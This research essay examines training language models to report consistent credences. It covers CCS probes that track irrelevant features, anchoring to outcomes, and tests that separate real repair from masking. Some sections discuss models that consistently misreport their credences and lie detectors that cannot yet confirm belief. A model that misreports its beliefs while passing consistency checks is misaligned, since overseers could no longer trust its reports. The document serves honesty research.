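The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.50 to both. CCS was designed in the hope that few features of a model's activations other than knowledge would meet these conditions.

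Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize both terms of its loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of words, and the reverse to all others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe labels "Cats are mammals" false because "Are cats mammals?" has three words.

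They also proved that a probe's answers to any chosen questions can be reversed without changing its loss. Reversing an answer means replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 but not its square. The other term in the loss also stays the same, after a small correction that makes it treat 0 and 1 alike. So for every probe that tracks the truth, there are probes with the same loss that give every other pattern of answers.

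These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, the researchers had probes classify movie reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that used no correct answers during training fell to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

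In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third experiment involved classifying texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned Alice's opinion in the cases it affected.

Training a model to give the same credence under every elicitation method need not make it more honest. Let g be any rule that assigns each claim a number from 0 to 1. A model that gives g(x) for every claim x under every method has a pairwise loss (the penalty for disagreement between methods) of zero, whatever g is. The simplest g is a constant, but g could also be how often people assert the claim online, or how confident a character the model is imitating would be in it. The last two vary from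 claim to claim and look plausible, so a developer who checks only for constant answers won't detect them. Adding more elicitation methods doesn't help, because the model can give g(x) under those too.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods of this kind to still have difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's. But their probes started from random settings, while agreement training usually starts with a model whose readings already carry some information about the truth. A small amount of training might preserve that information. It could still be lost, since some of Dragonevskiy's models became consistent but lost accuracy.

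### Replies to the main objections

Developers can prevent agreement on a wrong value by anchoring the readings to outcomes. Ni and colleagues did this in two stages. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict its own sampling agreement on about 560,000 questions, then trained it further on 1,000 questions for which they knew whether its answers were correct. The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of several alternatives:

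| Source of confidence | Familiar question sets | Unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Training on sampling agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Training on 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Both stages, with 1,000 labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Both stages, with all 560,000 labels | 0.865 | 0.858 |

Training on sampling agreement alone reproduced its weaknesses. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the familiar question sets, sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Training on it alone gave 0.54, and adding the 1,000 labels raised the AUROC to 0.82. A fairly small number of known answers can therefore correct errors that would remain after training on agreement alone.

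In this experiment, a small component added to the model produced the confidence, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities the model writes would improve as much. Anchoring to outcomes also requires questions whose answers someone can check. For other questions, the developer has to hope that the improvement carries over, as it did to the unfamiliar question sets. Anchoring makes reports better calibrated by pushing them towards the truth, but it doesn't necessarily make them sincere.

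Anchoring is especially important if the training includes pressured prompts. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.02 to the claim that the moon landing was faked when asked neutrally, and 0.95 under pressure. A loss that penalizes only the difference pulls both numbers towards their average, 0.485. The model would become more consistent partly by making its neutral answer less accurate. To avoid this, the developer can hold the neutral answer fixed or train both answers towards the known truth.

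Another objection is that training may change a model's reports without changing its beliefs. A model might learn to write whatever number fits its bets, while the signal that once produced its stated probability stays the same. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* partly answers this objection. It trained the step from belief to action and kept the model's original probabilities fixed, so the training did not push the reports towards whatever the decisions implied.

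Training a model to act on its reported credences makes it more honest if honesty means that reports predict actions. The training may not help if reports are also meant to reveal an internal credence, because a model that reported 0.30 while some internal signal corresponded to 0.50 would learn to act on the 0.30.

Penalizing disagreement can also destroy its value as a warning sign. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of claims, and its readings differ by more than 0.20 on 40% of the claims it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. Out of 100 claims, it will on average show large disagreements on eight wrong answers and eight right ones. An answer with a large disagreement therefore has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers, so it is worth checking. If training removes the disagreements but leaves the errors, the developer loses this information.

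Keeping some formats out of training preserves part of the warning. For example, a developer could train a model's stated probabilities and bets to agree and use reference lotteries only for testing, where a gap between the lotteries and the other two would still suggest a problem. The held-out format has to differ substantially from the trained ones, because training on one kind of bet may teach a model to handle a similar kind without changing anything deeper. In the decision experiment, directly trained models made more errors when training had omitted a whole class of framings than when it had included a similar framing.

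The developer also has to avoid using the held-out results to choose between many versions of a model. If someone trains 50 versions and keeps the one with the smallest lottery gap, the lotteries have become part of the training process even though no version trained on them. A safer plan is to use one held-out format during development and save another for a single final test.

### Tests that separate repair from masking

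Training repairs a disagreement if it brings the readings under the control of one credence. It masks the disagreement if it only makes the trained outputs match. The two possibilities predict different results when researchers look beyond the trained outputs:

| Test | Result if training repaired the disagreement | Result if training masked it | Whether researchers have run it |
|---|---|---|---|
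| Held-out formats | Untrained formats also move into agreement | Only the trained formats agree | Yes, in part, with mixed results |
| AUROC | Every format still separates right answers from wrong ones at least as well | At least one format gets worse | Yes, but usually for only one or two formats |
| New evidence | All formats move to the same new credence | The formats agree until new evidence arrives | On untrained models, but not after agreement training |
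| Actions | Decisions contain no information about the truth beyond the report | Decisions still contain extra information | On untrained models, but apparently not after agreement training |
| Internal signals | The signals behind all the readings change together | Only the last steps towards the trained outputs change | Only for related kinds of training |

Evidence is mixed on whether training transfers to formats the model wasn't trained on. Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between stated confidence and pairwise choices, while the decision experiment found partial transfer to new framings. Neither study trained two elicitation methods to match each other and then tested a third. If a model gave 0.80 by stated probabilities and bets after such training, but still gave 0.70 by lotteries, the agreement would not have fully transferred to the third method.

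AUROC can reveal when a model's credences agree only because it gives every claim nearly the same one, as Cacioli's model did when most of its training targets were 95%. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the credences. Training could shift all the stated probabilities to match the average bet without changing their order or teaching the model which claims deserve more confidence. A repair can also lower the AUROC of the best format if the developer chooses a worse format as the anchor. Researchers should therefore report AUROC for every format before and after training, using the same answers.

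#### Response to new evidence

Two credences can be equal and still rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, the observer should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both have a credence of 0.50 that the next toss will land heads. If another 16 tosses produce only four heads, the first observer should move to 6/20, or 0.30, and the second only to 25/58, or 0.43.

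Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coins like this to test nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They measured the "weight" of a model's belief, which is the number of new tosses it is worth. To do so, they varied the share of heads in the old and new evidence and fitted the equation

new reading = constant + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads).

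The weight is the number of new tosses multiplied by a/S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64. If a format squeezes all its probabilities towards 0.50, a and S shrink by the same factor and the weight doesn't change, so the test can compare formats that use the probability scale differently.

The results of two elicitation methods often depended on different evidence. One method read the token probabilities of heads and tails as the next outcome, and the other asked the model for an estimate. Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses given to Llama 3.1 8B. The token probability followed that share with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean an equal change, while the model's estimate had a slope of only 0.02. When the researchers instead told the model the coin's probability of heads, the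 token probability hardly changed, with a slope of 0.01, while the estimate followed the stated figure.

Models could weigh the same evidence differently even when both questions asked for an estimate. The researchers told the models how many of 64 tosses had come up heads, then asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal observer would give the evidence a weight of 64 under both questions. Qwen3 32B gave it a weight of 128 under the question about 100 tosses and 42 under the question about the next toss. For the largest model, Qwen3.5 397B, the weights were 9 and 25, respectively.

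Reasoning made a large difference. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then treated the 64 tosses as equivalent to between 58 and 67 tosses, whether they had seen every toss or only the counts. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 in both cases, while GPT-6 Sol gave the counts 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. Leading models may therefore do well on this test when the evidence is easy to count, though most evidence is hard to count.

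Researchers could run a similar test after agreement training. Suppose the model's stated probability and its bets now both put the Baikal claim at 0.80. The researcher then gives the model a survey report whose contents are four times as likely if the claim is false. The odds should fall from 4 to 1 to even, so both the stated probability and the probability implied by the bets should fall to 0.50. If the stated probability falls to 0.50 but the bets still imply 0.80, training has made the original numbers match without making them come from a common source.

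Nobody seems to have run this test on a model trained for agreement. Li and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which one model learns a prediction from examples that resemble evidence and another learns the target probability directly. Researchers would then compare how quickly the two models revise the prediction.

Li and colleagues' steering experiment suggests why such a comparison is worth making. They added a pattern to the activations of two models with 8 billion parameters, which made the models predict the next toss as if they had seen a different record but hardly changed their estimates. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the edit's effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, while 42% and 43% of a real record's effect remained. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the edit's effect. In the newer Qwen3.8 27B, however, the effect of an edit lasted about as well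 as that of a real record. Training changes a model's weights, not just its activations in one conversation, so its effects might last longer.

#### Actions and internal signals

Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about the truth that its stated probabilities leave out. Agreement training could make a model pass by adding that information to its stated probabilities, which would be an improvement, or merely by removing it from its decisions.

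In the earlier example, a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but the disease is more common among the 40 it diagnoses as ill (20 cases) than among the other 60 (10 cases). The best repair would make the reports reflect this difference, with the model stating 50% for the 40 patients and about 17% for the others. If a developer instead trains the decisions to follow the original reports, the model will treat all 100 patients alike. It will either diagnose everyone, including 70 healthy people, or diagnose nobody and miss 30 cases. Its decisions will then add no information to its reports, but only because training has removed the useful information from the decisions.

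Training the step from belief to action could lose information in this way. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compared decisions with the models' own probabilities, not with outcomes, so its results don't show whether this happened. A researcher can check by measuring how well the reports and decisions together predict the truth before and after training. After a genuine repair, they should predict it at least as well as before.

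A model that consistently misreports its credence might pass all the other tests, but a test of internal signals could catch it. Such a test could start with the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after a model's answer. Changing this signal should move stated probabilities, bets and lottery choices together if training repaired the disagreement between them, but might move only some of them if training masked it. Guo and colleagues' confidence training most clearly changed how late layers produced the confidence numbers, but it didn't aim for agreement between elicitation methods.

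If one signal moved every reading, that would show that the readings have a common cause, but not that the signal is a credence. It could instead represent the opinion of a character like Alice, or the answer the model expects the user to want. Tools for reading beliefs from activations can't yet determine which of these it represents. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.
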